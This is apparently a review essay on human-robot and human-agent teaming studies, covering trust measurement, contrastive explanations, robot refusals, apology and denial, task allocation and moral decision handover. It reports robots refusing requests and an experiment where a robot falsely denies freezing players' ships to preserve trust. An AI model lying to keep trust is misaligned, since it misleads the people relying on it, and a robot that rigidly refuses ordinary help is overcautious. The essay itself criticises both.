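A robot could save its teammates time by explaining more to those likely to misjudge it, but it would first have to identify them. Researchers often measure a person's general disposition to trust with a questionnaire. In *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) tested a popular one on data from three experiments with scouting robots, including those from 2016 and 2018. The questionnaire's twelve items are about other people, such as whether most people keep their promises, and its designers wrote it for research on online shopping.

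Questionnaire scores didn't predict whether people would follow the robot's first recommendation in any of the experiments. In the third, people who scored higher followed the robot less often afterwards. In that experiment, 148 people searched 45 buildings with a robot that learned from experience. The robot either gave no explanations, explained its decisions, or explained both its decisions and what it had learned. These differences accounted for only about 4% of the variation in how often people followed the robot.

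Early behaviour was more informative. The robot made its first mistake at the sixth building, and people who followed its advice at the seventh went on to follow about 19 percentage points more of the remaining recommendations than people who didn't. A robot can observe this choice without interrupting anyone, but it only helps the robot predict how often a person will follow its advice, not whether they will follow it at the right times. Someone who follows every recommendation and someone who has correctly worked out that only the camera is broken could both accept the advice at the seventh building.

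### Full and contrastive explanations

The scouting robot decides what to include in its message without knowing what its teammate wants to know. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (February 2026), Winikoff has the agent select its reasons according to the question it is asked. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent has beliefs about the world, desires (its goals), and intentions (the plans it has committed to). Its programmers arrange the goals and plans in a tree, with conditions and preferences attached to the branches. The agent can then draw its explanations from this tree, as the scouting robot does from its POMDP.

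In Winikoff's main example, an agent wants coffee. It can use a staff card to get some from the kitchen, use the machine in Ann's office if she is there, or buy a better cup at a shop. It fetches its own card. A full answer to "why did you do that?" contains six reasons:

- It wants coffee from the kitchen.
- It has its own card.
- A staff card is available.
- Ann isn't in her office.
- It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.
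- It prefers its own card to a colleague's.

If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card *instead of a colleague's*, only two of these reasons remain: it has its own card, and it prefers to use it. The agent finds them by comparing where the two options sit in the tree. It drops goals that both options serve and conditions for earlier steps, and keeps the reasons that mattered where the options branch. If the person doesn't name an alternative, the agent considers every plausible one and keeps any reason that helps explain why it wasn't chosen.

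Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to measure how much shorter contrastive explanations were than full ones. Once the full explanations had more than about ten reasons, the typical length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly constant.

He then tested both kinds of explanation on people, using a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Participants read about three situations for each machine and what it did in each, and received a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. He analysed 104 of the 161 responses, excluding 30 for failed attention checks and 27 because two measures of the same person's trust disagreed too much.

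People trusted both machines about half a point more on a five-point scale with contrastive explanations than with full ones. But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who got the full explanation were significantly less sure that the machine had done the right thing than people who got none.

When participants compared the two kinds side by side, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations and the full one in two others. The wording suggests why. In one situation, the drone had agreed to guide a rescuer but flew towards a charging station because its battery was low. The contrastive explanation was that it flew there instead of charging because it had not yet reached the station. This was true, but a waiting rescuer would want to know why the drone was leaving, and only the full explanation mentioned the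 low battery.

The contrastive explanation was faithful in this case, but it answered a question nobody was likely to ask. Winikoff recommends letting people name the alternative themselves, much as HAC-ER's drone operators could do by clicking on a different task.

In both situations where the drone was delivering supplies, the full explanation cited a task to *guide* the rescuer, which didn't match the description participants had just read. This mismatch may have lowered trust in the drone independently of the explanation's length. Some of the other differences were only just significant, and the study ran dozens of tests.

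Explanations understandably helped little here, though they had helped a lot with the faulty scouting robot. Winikoff's participants had already read that the pancake robot had no mixer before they read that this was why it was mixing by hand. The scouting robot's better messages gave people new information they could act on, such as a warning about conflicting sensor readings.

Both of Winikoff's machines also behaved sensibly in every situation, so more trust in them was always justified, and the experiment can't show whether a contrastive explanation would help people catch a mistake. To find out, a researcher could make the drone misread a full battery as empty and abandon the rescuer, then count how many people in each group object.

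## A firefighting robot that refuses a request

Winikoff's participants only read about a drone that left a waiting rescuer. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people, 14 in person and 24 online, took the rescuer's role in a 20-minute game, searching a burning building with a robot. They could put out some fires alone but needed the robot's help with others. When nobody was calling it, the robot searched the building by itself, sometimes out of sight.

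Halfway through the game, each player needed the robot at a fire and it didn't come. The player couldn't see that it was helping somebody else out of the building. Half the players got the message "I'm busy." The others read "I can't come to help you right now" and an explanation that the robot first had to help someone evacuate. The robot came back after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was the same for everyone.

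At nine points, the game asked players how much they trusted the robot "now".

| Average trust (1 to 10) | "I'm busy" | With the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| At the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

Trust fell by more than three points in both groups. By the end, players who knew the reason had regained almost all of it, while the others had regained about half.

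Webb and colleagues suggest that the reason did not prevent the drop because people react emotionally to a rejection before they think it over. The timing of the question may also explain this. Players gave the rating at the moment of the refusal, while facing a fire they couldn't put out alone. The reason didn't help them put it out, so a low rating may only have reflected that the robot wasn't coming.

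The reason became useful once players could compare it with what the robot did. The words "right now" and "first" implied that the robot would come later, and it did. A player who knew about the evacuation could then treat the refusal as an exception, while one who had read only "I'm busy" could not tell whether the robot would refuse again at the next fire.

### Able to help, but not helping

The robot could have come and didn't, so its refusal raised doubts about its integrity (whether it served the team's goals) rather than its skill. Such doubts can be hard to remove. *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) summarises psychological research which found that people judge skill mainly by successes and integrity mainly by failures. People still think a mathematician who solves a hard problem is good after she slips in addition, but they remember a student for the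 one exam she cheated on. Similarly, helping with five fires shows that a robot can fight fires, but not that it will come when it has something else to do.

An earlier experiment with real robots shows how these doubts develop. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024), Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues asked 22 people to search a large room in Bristol for imaginary gas leaks with two small wheeled robots, which experimenters secretly drove. For half the participants, the robots stopped responding for three minutes. The screen showed a warning about a possible communications problem, then showed the robot as unavailable whenever someone called it.

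One participant first assumed that the signal was faulty, but after three or four failed calls "started to wonder whether there was an integrity issue." Another thought the robots were doing "something selfish", while others guessed that they were "doing something more important". The robots were actually continuing around the edge of the room. With so little information, people had to guess the motive, whereas the reason given in the firefighting game provided a good one.

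Most of these participants had never worked with a robot before, and they had met these robots only minutes earlier. Researchers call the initial trust in such teams **swift trust**. It is provisional, and people grant it because the job can't wait until they know each other. They base it on appearances and on the supplier's reputation. One participant reasoned that the university wouldn't have used a machine it expected to fail, while another dismissed the robots as toys. Swift trust is probably fragile because one bad experience makes up so much of the evidence. When the robots started responding again after three minutes out of contact, one participant was willing to return only to "half trust", which seems sensible now that they were known to cut out.

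People's reliance on the robots changed less than their trust. Participants who experienced the outage sent the robots almost three times as many messages as the others did and did more of the solo tasks, but they completed about as many joint tasks (4.4 on average, compared with 4.9). They had little choice, because the joint tasks required a robot.

A real team can't stop every few minutes to rate their trust, so Webb and Hunt suggest watching how people move instead. In the Bristol experiment, changes in trust correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot they used most. Tracking this might give an early warning that trust is falling. But people also stayed closer to the robot that happened to circle the room in their direction, so a robot that judged trust by closeness could mistake a shared route for trust.

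### Was it the reason that helped?

The best evidence that the explanation helped in the firefighting game is the gap between the two groups' final ratings, 6.21 and 7.89. A gap at least that large would be fairly unlikely if the messages made no difference (p = 0.026). But with only 19 people in each group, the true size of the effect is uncertain.

Webb and colleagues also gave players a 20-question trust questionnaire before and after the game, and these results are much less convincing.

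| Questionnaire score | Before | After | Fall | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 70.59 | 64.24 | 6.35 | 0.047 |
| With the reason | 72.20 | 66.41 | 5.79 | 0.090 |

The first fall is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level and the second isn't. Webb and colleagues take this as further evidence that the reason helped. But the two falls differ by only 0.56 points, and the researchers would have had to compare them directly to show that the reason made a difference. They also used a test designed for two separate groups, which ignores that each person gave both a "before" and an "after" score. A more suitable test could have made the first fall non-significant or the second significant.

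Players filled in the first questionnaire before the training session that showed them what the robot could do. The scores may therefore have fallen partly because the simple game robot disappointed them, regardless of what it said when it refused. Scores on two extra questions, about whether the robot had integrity and whether it acted as part of the team, rose among players who got the reason and fell among those who didn't, but the researchers report no significance test for these changes.

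Even the gap in the final ratings may not be due to the reason the robot gave. "I'm busy" is rather rude, while the other message acknowledged the request and suggested that the robot would come later. Courtesy could matter, since some people in Bristol took offence at being told that a robot was unavailable. A third group could have tested this by receiving a polite message with no reason, such as "I can't come right now, but I'll be there as soon as I can." If their trust had recovered just as well, the robot would not have needed to mention an evacuation.

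The players also couldn't check whether the robot's reason was true. The robot was in fact evacuating someone in both versions of the game, so it deserved equal trust from both groups. But a robot that kept patrolling instead of answering the call could have sent the same message. The experiment therefore measures recovered trust, not calibrated trust. It doesn't measure voluntary reliance either, because players had to use the robot for the larger fires.

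A follow-up study could give half the players a false reason and then let all of them find out whether theirs was true, perhaps by meeting the rescued person at the exit or finding nobody there. Players could then choose whether to call the robot for the next fire or fight it another way. If the explanation helped to calibrate trust, players who had been given a false reason should call the robot less often than the others.

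### Apologies, denials and promises

Trust repair is an attempt to restore trust after an agent has let someone down. In *Having The Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert (2022) describe four ways to do it with words. An apology expresses regret, a denial rejects the blame, an explanation gives the cause, and a promise commits the agent to doing better.

Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2021), in *Trust repair in human-agent teams*, tested explanations and regret separately. Their 66 participants, mostly students, crossed hostile territory in a shooting game while an agent warned them about enemies. The agent's second piece of advice was wrong, and participants ran into an armed enemy. The agent then admitted the mistake to everyone. It also explained to some that the enemy had been carrying an ally's weapon, which had confused it, told others "I am really sorry", and gave some both messages.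 Across all groups, average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 5.06 to 4.01 after the mistake and rose to 4.44 after the agent's message.

Only people who heard both the explanation and the regret regained a statistically significant amount of trust. Regret alone came close to significance (p = 0.056), but the explanation alone did not (p = 0.142). In interviews afterwards, some people said the explanation had reassured them, while others became more suspicious when they learned how easily the agent could make a mistake.

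Kox and colleagues conclude that regret was crucial, but the groups already differed before they heard these messages. The people who later heard both had lost the most trust after the mistake, so they had the most to regain. They ended up trusting the agent less than people who heard neither. The messages also made no significant difference to people's willingness to follow the agent's next piece of advice, which was correct. This matters if the purpose of repairing trust is to get people to use good advice again.

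Sebo and colleagues compared apologies with denials in a competitive game. A small humanoid robot promised 82 players that it wouldn't freeze their spaceships, then froze them. It told some players that it had pressed the wrong button, and with others it celebrated. After the round it either apologised or denied having done it. Players soon had a chance to freeze the robot's ship in return, although another option would usually have earned them more points.

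| Players who retaliated at the first chance | Robot apologised | Robot denied it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot had claimed it was an accident | 14% | 29% |
| Robot had celebrated | 30% | 60% |

After the supposed accident, players also trusted the robot more if it apologised (3.54 out of 7) than if it issued a denial (2.73). When it had celebrated, trust ratings at the end of the game did not differ significantly between the apology and the denial. Earlier research on people found that denying a deliberate wrong can preserve more trust than apologising for it, but does more damage if the lie comes out. Sebo and colleagues rightly warn designers against using denials this way. The robot's denials were false, so any trust they preserved would have been undeserved. People may also dislike denials. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denials caused more discomfort than apologies or compensation,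 whether the robot lacked skill or integrity.

Promises are risky if the same problem could happen again. *Robot Broken Promise?*, an online study of repeated failures, found that people lost more trust in a robot that broke a promise than in one that had given a general apology. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) describes an experiment in which promising and then failing again did more harm than not responding at all. The firefighting robot will have to refuse again whenever somebody else needs it more, so it shouldn't promise always to come. It could safely promise to come once the evacuation is over, as long as it tells the player about any further delay.

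The evidence suggests that words alone don't repair much trust. Esterwood and Robert combined 22 studies with 3,763 participants and found that apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was "so small that it's not practically meaningful", as Esterwood told Hindi (2025) in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*. The gap of 1.7 points in the firefighting game looks large by comparison, which is a reason to repeat the experiment with more people before relying on the result.

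Evidence that people can check may work better than a well-worded message. According to *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's apologies made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief that it was reliable. Pessimistic participants cared more about seeing the mistake corrected. The paper recommends that robots show people evidence they can verify, such as a photograph of the workspace. The firefighting robot could have sent a picture of the person it was leading out, which would also have made a false excuse harder to give.

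### When an explanation should lower trust

In a more recent experiment, one honest explanation reduced people's trust in their partner. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, sent 44 students on two simulated military missions behind a partner that could detect explosives. The partner was a virtual soldier for half the students and a virtual robot for the rest. In both missions, an explosive went off just ahead of them. The partner explained one explosion by saying its sensor had been too weak to detect the device, and the other by saying it had knowingly taken a risk by choosing the quickest route because they were losing time.

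| Average rating (1 to 5), after the explosion → after the explanation | Weak sensor | Chose speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 2.4 → 3.0 | 2.4 → 2.8 |
| Benevolence: concern for the person's interests | 3.1 → 3.8 | 3.2 → 2.7 |
| Integrity: honesty and acceptable principles | 3.0 → 3.8 | 3.1 → 3.2 |

The pattern was the same for the soldier and the robot. The weak-sensor explanation improved all three ratings, while the explanation about speed improved only the ability rating and made the partner seem less concerned for the person.

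The firefighting robot also made a deliberate choice, yet trust in it recovered after it gave its reason. The reasons probably account for much of the difference. The firefighting robot put somebody's escape ahead of fighting a fire, whereas the military guide put speed ahead of its teammate's safety. A person who learns this about a guide has good grounds for trusting it less on the next mission. Kox and colleagues also argue that a fall in trust can be a useful adjustment to what a partner is really like. On that view, the explanation about speed worked, even though it would count as failing to repair trust.

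The recovery in trust after the weak-sensor explanation is harder to justify. People rated the guide's ability higher after hearing that its sensor was too weak, although nobody had repaired or replaced the sensor. Some participants blamed only the equipment and not the guide, but that distinction is of little use to someone following the guide past explosives. Participants' first ratings may have been too low because the explosion had just startled them, and trust may have risen with time alone. The experiment can't separate these effects from the effect of the explanation, because everyone received one.

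An explanation gives better grounds for renewed trust if it says the fault has been fixed. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), one robot explained that a smudge on its cameras had caused a wrong delivery and that a staff member had since cleaned the lens. If that is true, the next delivery should go better.

A refusal can also give people reason to trust a robot more. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives the example of a nurse robot that doesn't fetch a patient's glass of water because someone nearby is showing signs of cardiac arrest. The thirsty patient would presumably want the robot to do the same if they were the one in cardiac arrest. In a less clear-cut example from the paper, a cleaning robot refuses to wipe up a spill because another robot will clean that floor later. That may be true, but if people are walking through the spill, they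 should conclude that the robot follows its schedule too rigidly.

### Enough trust to carry on

A team in a burning building needs only satisficing trust, which is enough trust for the next task, even if that is less than it had before. How much is enough depends on what could go wrong.

Suppose a firefighter can deal with a fire in 4 minutes by fetching a colleague, or in 2 minutes if the robot comes when she calls. If the robot refuses, she loses a minute and still has to fetch the colleague, which makes 5 minutes. If the chance that it comes is *p*, calling it takes 2*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 3*p* minutes on average. That is less than 4 whenever *p* is above one third, so she should call the robot even if she expects it to refuse six times out of ten.

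Now suppose that she can enter a room only if the robot holds the door open behind her. She might want to be 99% sure that it will before she goes in. An explanation that raised her confidence from 60% to 80% would change neither decision. She already trusted the robot enough to call it to a fire, and she would still trust it far too little to depend on it for her escape. The team should find another way to keep the door open rather than try to reassure her.

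Webb and Hunt argue that how much control people keep should depend on how much they trust the robot and what is at stake. An unreliable drone flying near civilians should have little freedom, while a slow robot mapping an empty building could work alone. They also argue that a robot that must choose between continuing its task and helping a civilian evacuate should ideally pass the decision to a person.

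The robot in the firefighting game made that choice alone. If it had asked, "Someone needs help getting out. Should I take them first?", the player would have known about the evacuation and had a say in it. But asking takes time, and a player who can see only her own fire may give the wrong answer. A commander could avoid the delay by deciding before the mission that evacuations always come first. The robot could then cite a rule the player already knew, and she would have less reason to wonder whose side it was on. Teams that form in a hurry may have no time to agree on such rules, so Webb and Hunt suggest that the emergency services standardise them in advance.

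## Agents that hand tasks over and say why

Rules that a team agrees on before a mission can't cover every task that comes up, so the team has to decide during the mission whether a person or an agent should take each of the others. In some experimental teams an agent decides, and the person needs to know why it gave her a task or kept one for itself.

### The ladder of trust

Designers have traditionally divided work between people and machines in advance, by listing what each does better. Baber and colleagues want the division to change during a mission as teammates gain and lose trust in one another. They describe this as moving up and down a **ladder of trust** and illustrate it with their simulated maze, where one agent's tokens are traps for the others.

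Four agents explore the maze. A leader shows the way, a collector gathers tokens, a gate-user goes through as many gates as it can, and a neutral agent follows the leader. Baber and colleagues score each agent from 0 to 3 on four jobs. An agent gets a 3 if it can do the job alone, a 2 if it can do it alone but not always reliably, a 1 if it needs help with part of it, and a 0 if it can't do it.

| | Leader | Collector | Gate-user | Neutral agent |
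|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move through the maze | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Help teammates | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Gather tokens | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Communicate | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | 6 | 9 | 5 | 9 |

The total shows how flexible an agent is, but not who should take a particular task. For example, the collector and the neutral agent both total 9, but only the neutral agent can help a trapped teammate without help from others.

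Suppose the leader walks into a trap. The neutral agent is the most capable rescuer if it is close enough and not busy. Its teammates also have to judge how likely it is to succeed (predictability) and whether it will put the rescue ahead of its own goals (integrity). If it ignored the last two calls for help, it may be better to send the collector, which would come but would need support. Baber and colleagues accept this second-best choice as long as the substitute is also likely to respect the mission's moral and legal limits.

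In Hunt and colleagues' version, each teammate keeps running estimates of the others' capability, predictability and integrity, and a task goes ahead once the relevant estimates reach a threshold. Teammates judge the integrity of each action rather than the agent's character, so picking up a token counts against the collector only when a teammate is stuck nearby. An agent's reputation is the history of these judgements.

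Baber and colleagues don't say how they combine the three judgements into one score. They report that trust rose and fell in their simulations, which involved no people, but they give no figures. The scheme could also keep a good teammate at the bottom of the ladder, because an agent that loses trust gets fewer tasks and so fewer chances to regain it. If the neutral agent ignored those calls because its radio had failed, the team might keep sending a worse rescuer long after the radio was fixed, unless the agent could explain what had happened.

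Baber and colleagues suggest treating an allocation as a kind of contract, which the agent doing the task negotiates with the teammates it affects. Negotiation takes effort. In the maze, an agent that sends a message on its turn can't also move. It may also have to translate its messages, since a red square means a token to the collector and a trap to the leader.

The three elements are hard to measure in a real team. In the Bristol experiment, Milivojevic and colleagues treated joint tasks as a sign of integrity and frequent messages as a sign that the robots were hard to predict. The outage led people to rate the robots' integrity lower than the other group did, but it hardly changed the number of joint tasks. An agent that estimated integrity from joint tasks would have missed the lower ratings.

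### Explaining requests and refusals

In *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That, Dave* (Schadd, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2022), agents could ask teammates to take over a task, and could accept or decline such requests. One of the two simulated jobs was damage control on a naval ship. A person and two agents each followed a route through the ship, putting out fires and repairing faulty systems. They could all repair everything, but some took much longer than others, so swapping tasks often made sense.

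An agent that received a request on the ship went through these rules in order:

1. Accept if it has no other tasks.
2. Decline if the teammate who is asking is better at the task.
3. Decline if the task is too far away.
4. Decline if it has many more tasks waiting than the teammate does.
5. Otherwise, accept.

A "no" without a reason could therefore mean three things. Someone who learns the reason should ask again later if the agent is busy, but stop asking it to repair radar if it is bad at that.

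Schadd and colleagues first tried the rules on teams of five agents that knew each other's skills perfectly. Swapping tasks by skill alone reduced the time needed by 46% in easy scenarios and 43% in difficult ones. When agents also considered distance and workload, the savings fell to 42% and 34%. The researchers suspect that they set the limits for these two rules badly. If so, an agent that declined a task because it was "too far away" would be explaining its decision accurately, even though the decision was poor.

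The main experiment had 44 participants, but the data from eight were lost to technical problems. Each of the remaining 36 did the ship job and a search for victims in collapsed buildings, one with agents that explained their requests and replies and the other with agents that didn't. Afterwards, the participants predicted what the agents would do in new situations, such as whether HAL would accept a request from SKY.

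People predicted better after working with the explaining agents, scoring 0.74 versus 0.59 on a scale from −1 (all wrong) to 1 (all right). They also gave more valid reasons for sending, accepting or declining requests (an average of 7.67 versus 4.67), and mentioned workload about twice as often. However, they were no better at naming the best teammate for a task or the best task for a teammate. People could watch the agents work throughout, so they may have learned about skills that way and needed the explanations mainly for what they couldn't see, such as the workload rule.

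People who got no explanations made worse predictions than people who got them, but were about as confident. They apparently didn't notice what they were missing, so an agent can't rely on its teammates to ask for an explanation.

Schadd and colleagues conclude that better mental models did not lead to better team performance. But they report only ratings for the teams that included people, not how long the jobs took or whether people made better swaps. Ratings of how smoothly the team worked together did not differ. The text reports no significant effect on mental effort, but the table of results gives p = 0.012, so the evidence is unclear. They did not measure trust. The experiment shows that explanations can improve a mental model, but it does not show what people then do with it.

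### Handing moral decisions to a person

Some tasks should go to a person even if an agent could do them faster. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) tried handing such tasks to healthcare professionals in a simulated pandemic. An agent assigned patients to intensive care, a ward or home, but left moral dilemmas to the professional, who could also take back any other decision.

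The agent gave each patient 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average and 1 for mild. It then added or subtracted up to a quarter of a point each for age, profession, gender and family situation. The professional had said beforehand which groups, if any, should have priority. Patients with at least 2.5 points went to intensive care, and those with at least 1.5 to the ward. If two patients had the same score and there was only one bed, the agent handed the decision over.

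Under these rules, a severely ill patient from the lower-priority group on all four counts would score 2 and go to the ward, while an average case from the higher-priority groups would score 3 and get intensive care. The agent would not treat this as a dilemma because the scores differ, though most doctors surely would. The person therefore needs to know about the decisions the agent keeps as well as the ones it hands over. But the professionals made little use of explanations during the task, though they later called them useful. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest this may be due to time pressure or too much trust in the agent.

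Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, tested a similar arrangement in a simulated fire. They recruited 72 people, mostly young and highly educated, from their university and personal contacts. Each person searched two burning office buildings for victims, with a different firefighting agent in each. The agents estimated how morally sensitive each decision was, kept the less sensitive ones and left the rest to the person. The person could take a decision from the agent or give it one.

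The estimates came from 54 people's ratings of situations that the researchers had developed with the Rotterdam Fire Brigade. When an agent found mildly injured victims in a burning office, it had to decide whether to put out the fire first or evacuate them first. If smoke was spreading fast, it calculated the sensitivity like this:

sensitivity = 2.20 + 0.31 × number of victims (+ 1.73 if nobody has found the source of the fire)

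Slower smoke lowered the sensitivity. The more autonomous agent handed over decisions with a sensitivity above 5.0, and the less autonomous one those above 3.5. The researchers chose these limits to fall on either side of 4.2, where raters on average became uncomfortable with an agent deciding. With two victims and a known source, the sensitivity is 2.82, so both agents would decide for themselves. If the source is unknown, it rises to 4.55, and only the less autonomous agent would hand the decision over.

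Both agents always stated the options, the estimated sensitivity and who should decide. One group of participants saw only this information. A second group also saw how much each feature, such as the unknown source, had added to the estimate. A third group instead saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

Verhagen and colleagues measured trust, agreement with the allocations, and **meaningful human control**, meaning that people stay morally responsible for what an agent does because they understand the situation and can act on that responsibility. They scored this control by how much in control people felt, what they knew about the situation, how well they understood the agent, whether they stepped in at the right times, and how responsible they felt. Each person's overall score was the lowest of the five, so feeling responsible could not make up for understanding the agent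 badly.

| | Less autonomous agent | More autonomous agent | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions given to the person | 70.6% | 18.6% | Not applicable |
| Trust in the agent's ability (0 to 7) | 5.92 | 5.65 | None found |
| Trust in its morals (0 to 7) | 5.81 | 5.44 | None found |
| Agreement people reported | Higher | Lower | None found |
| Allocations people left unchanged | More | Fewer | Fewest with consequences |
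| Meaningful human control | 50.6% | 46.9% | None found |

The differences between the agents were statistically significant except for trust in ability. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer more involvement to more autonomy. Some of the less autonomous agent's advantage comes from how they measured it. That agent had already given most decisions to the person, which left fewer to take back. With this agent, someone who never changed an allocation would also have got a perfect score for stepping in at the right times, but not with the other agent, which kept some decisions above 4.2.

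Only 53% of participants noticed any difference between the agents, even though one handed over nearly four times as many decisions as the other. Of the 38 who noticed, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent, 11 preferred the other and five had no preference. So fewer than a third of all participants noticed the difference and preferred more involvement.

Explaining consequences made people take back more decisions without reducing their trust in the agent or the agreement they reported. With the more autonomous agent, people given this explanation seemed to take decisions back more often as the decisions became more sensitive, while the other two groups showed no such rise. This pattern is consistent with the explanation helping people choose when to step in. But the rise appears in a graph of small groups of decisions, some with only 12, and the 4.2 limit reflects what made raters uncomfortable,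 not which decisions agents would get wrong. The explanations made no significant difference to how many victims the teams rescued.

Even with the more autonomous agent, people took back only 27% of the decisions at 4.2 or above that it had kept, though explaining consequences may have helped.

The explanation that changed people's behaviour described consequences that the researchers had written by hand before the experiment. The agent did not use these consequences to decide who should choose. The feature explanation showed how the agent had reached its allocation, by breaking down the estimate it had used. But the consequences told the person what was at stake, which may be more useful to someone about to make the decision. An agent could give both explanations, as long as it didn't present the consequences as its reason for handing the task over.

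### How much to explain, when and to whom

More explanation can apparently also make an agent look worse. In *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels*, Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues (2024) had 44 people set up a simulated computer network with an agent. The person connected the cables and the agent configured the devices. A researcher secretly played the agent, following a script.

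Each participant did one exercise with an agent that reported only that it was starting or finishing a task, and another with an agent that showed its commands and explained why it used them. The agent asked half the participants for permission before acting, and told the others what it was going to do. People rated the agent that explained less as more trustworthy (1.96 compared with 1.77) and more competent (1.84 compared with 1.67). Asking permission made no significant difference, and explanations didn't significantly change how well people felt they understood the agent.

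These ratings are strangely low. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), averages below 2 mean that people disagreed that either agent was trustworthy or competent, even though the researchers wrote the script to be accurate. If someone accidentally recorded the answers in reverse, the agent that explained more was the more trusted one. Nothing in the paper confirms such an error, but another team should repeat the experiment before anyone treats the result as a reason to explain less.

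If the result is right, the task may explain it. Most participants had some experience with computer networks, the exercises were for beginners, and only 14% asked for further explanation. The explanations also came as a stream of messages while people were trying to connect cables. Hauptman and colleagues think this made the agent seem less independent, as though it wanted more input. The experiment can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the interruptions, because the agent that explained more also wrote more often.

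In two design sessions, Hauptman and colleagues then asked 12 of the participants what they would want from an agent on a university's IT help team. They wanted to know how confident the agent was and what logic it had followed, more than which steps it was carrying out. They wanted more explanation for risky, complex or unfamiliar tasks, and less for routine ones. One retired engineer said he would be annoyed if the agent asked him the same question a third time.

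They also wanted a written record, since a human team leader would have to answer for the agent's mistakes. To provide one and still meet their wish for fewer interruptions, the agent could put its reasons for routine work in the team's existing ticketing system, where people can look them up, and interrupt only when someone has to make a decision. Hauptman and colleagues argue that an agent can safely have more autonomy if its explanations remain available like this. That may be true for network settings that somebody can change back, but reading the log afterwards won't help a victim whom an agent left in a burning office.

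In an earlier experiment from the Delft group, reported in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2022), 72 people worked with a simulated rescue robot that had four versions. One wrote only when it needed help, one reported what it was doing, and one also explained why. The fourth gave most reasons only once, and left out less important messages when fewer than five minutes remained.

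People trusted the three more talkative robots more than the nearly silent one, but adding reasons did not noticeably increase trust. Reasons did seem to affect reliance, measured as the share of victims that a person found first but left for the robot to rescue. Compared with the nearly silent robot, only the two that gave reasons clearly increased reliance. This measure doesn't show whether people were right to rely on the robot, which moved more slowly than they did. The extra messages did not appear to increase workload.

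The fourth robot did about as well as the one that always gave reasons, so an agent can probably leave out reasons its teammate already knows. In a human-agent collective, the agent would have to track which explanations each teammate has heard. Someone who joined at noon missed the morning's explanations, and anyone who heard them needs a new one if the agent's reason has changed. Teammates may also need to know about a handover that doesn't involve them directly, for example if the person taking the task was about to help them.

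The 2026 review *From testbeds to high-stakes work* cites a warning that people may become less able to detect and respond to failures as agents become more autonomous. If an agent says little about its routine work and contacts a person only when it needs a difficult decision, she may know too little about the situation to decide well. Brief reports of what the agent is doing could help her follow the situation, even if she doesn't need the reasons.

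When an agent hands over an urgent decision, it should start with what the person has to choose and what could go wrong. In the simulated fire, falling iron could block the exit if the team extinguished the fire first, and the fire could spread if they evacuated first. Both risks would fit in one short message. The agent could leave out the figures behind the 4.55 until someone asked or the team reviewed the mission.

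A robot can also explain a plan while there is still time to change it. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) describes a firefighting robot that proposes where to go next, explains why, and drives there by itself. Driving itself could help when smoke makes it hard to steer the robot by camera. A firefighter who knows that the corridor ahead has collapsed could object before the robot gets there, without approving every move.

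## Whether explanations help people reject an AI's wrong answers

A firefighter who knows that a corridor has collapsed can reject a robot's plan to drive down it, however good the robot's reasons sound. If she doesn't know, she may have little but the robot's explanation to judge the plan by. Researchers have studied this situation mostly with simpler tasks, in which one person answers a series of questions with advice from an AI. Because they know the right answers, they can count how often people accept wrong ones. Most of the trials with drones and robots did not measure this.

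By 2020 several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these experiments was more accurate than the people, often by a wide margin. In one of them, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. People could improve just by agreeing with the AI more often, so such an experiment can't show whether explanations help anyone notice its mistakes.

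### An AI no better than the people it advised

Bansal and colleagues therefore picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the people. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: classifying beer reviews as positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI got 42 of the 50 reviews right in each set, and 13 of the 20 logic questions. Participants who classified reviews earned an extra bonus for getting more than 90% right, which they couldn't do by always agreeing with the AI.

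On each task, one group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases that supported the answer. For the logic questions, it was an argument of one or two sentences. Some explanations supported only the AI's answer, while others also supported its second choice.

People classified 82% of the beer reviews correctly alone, and the AI classified 84% correctly. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89% right. On the other two tasks, people with the AI also did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. On the beer reviews, for example, people got 88% right with highlighted words supporting the AI's answer.

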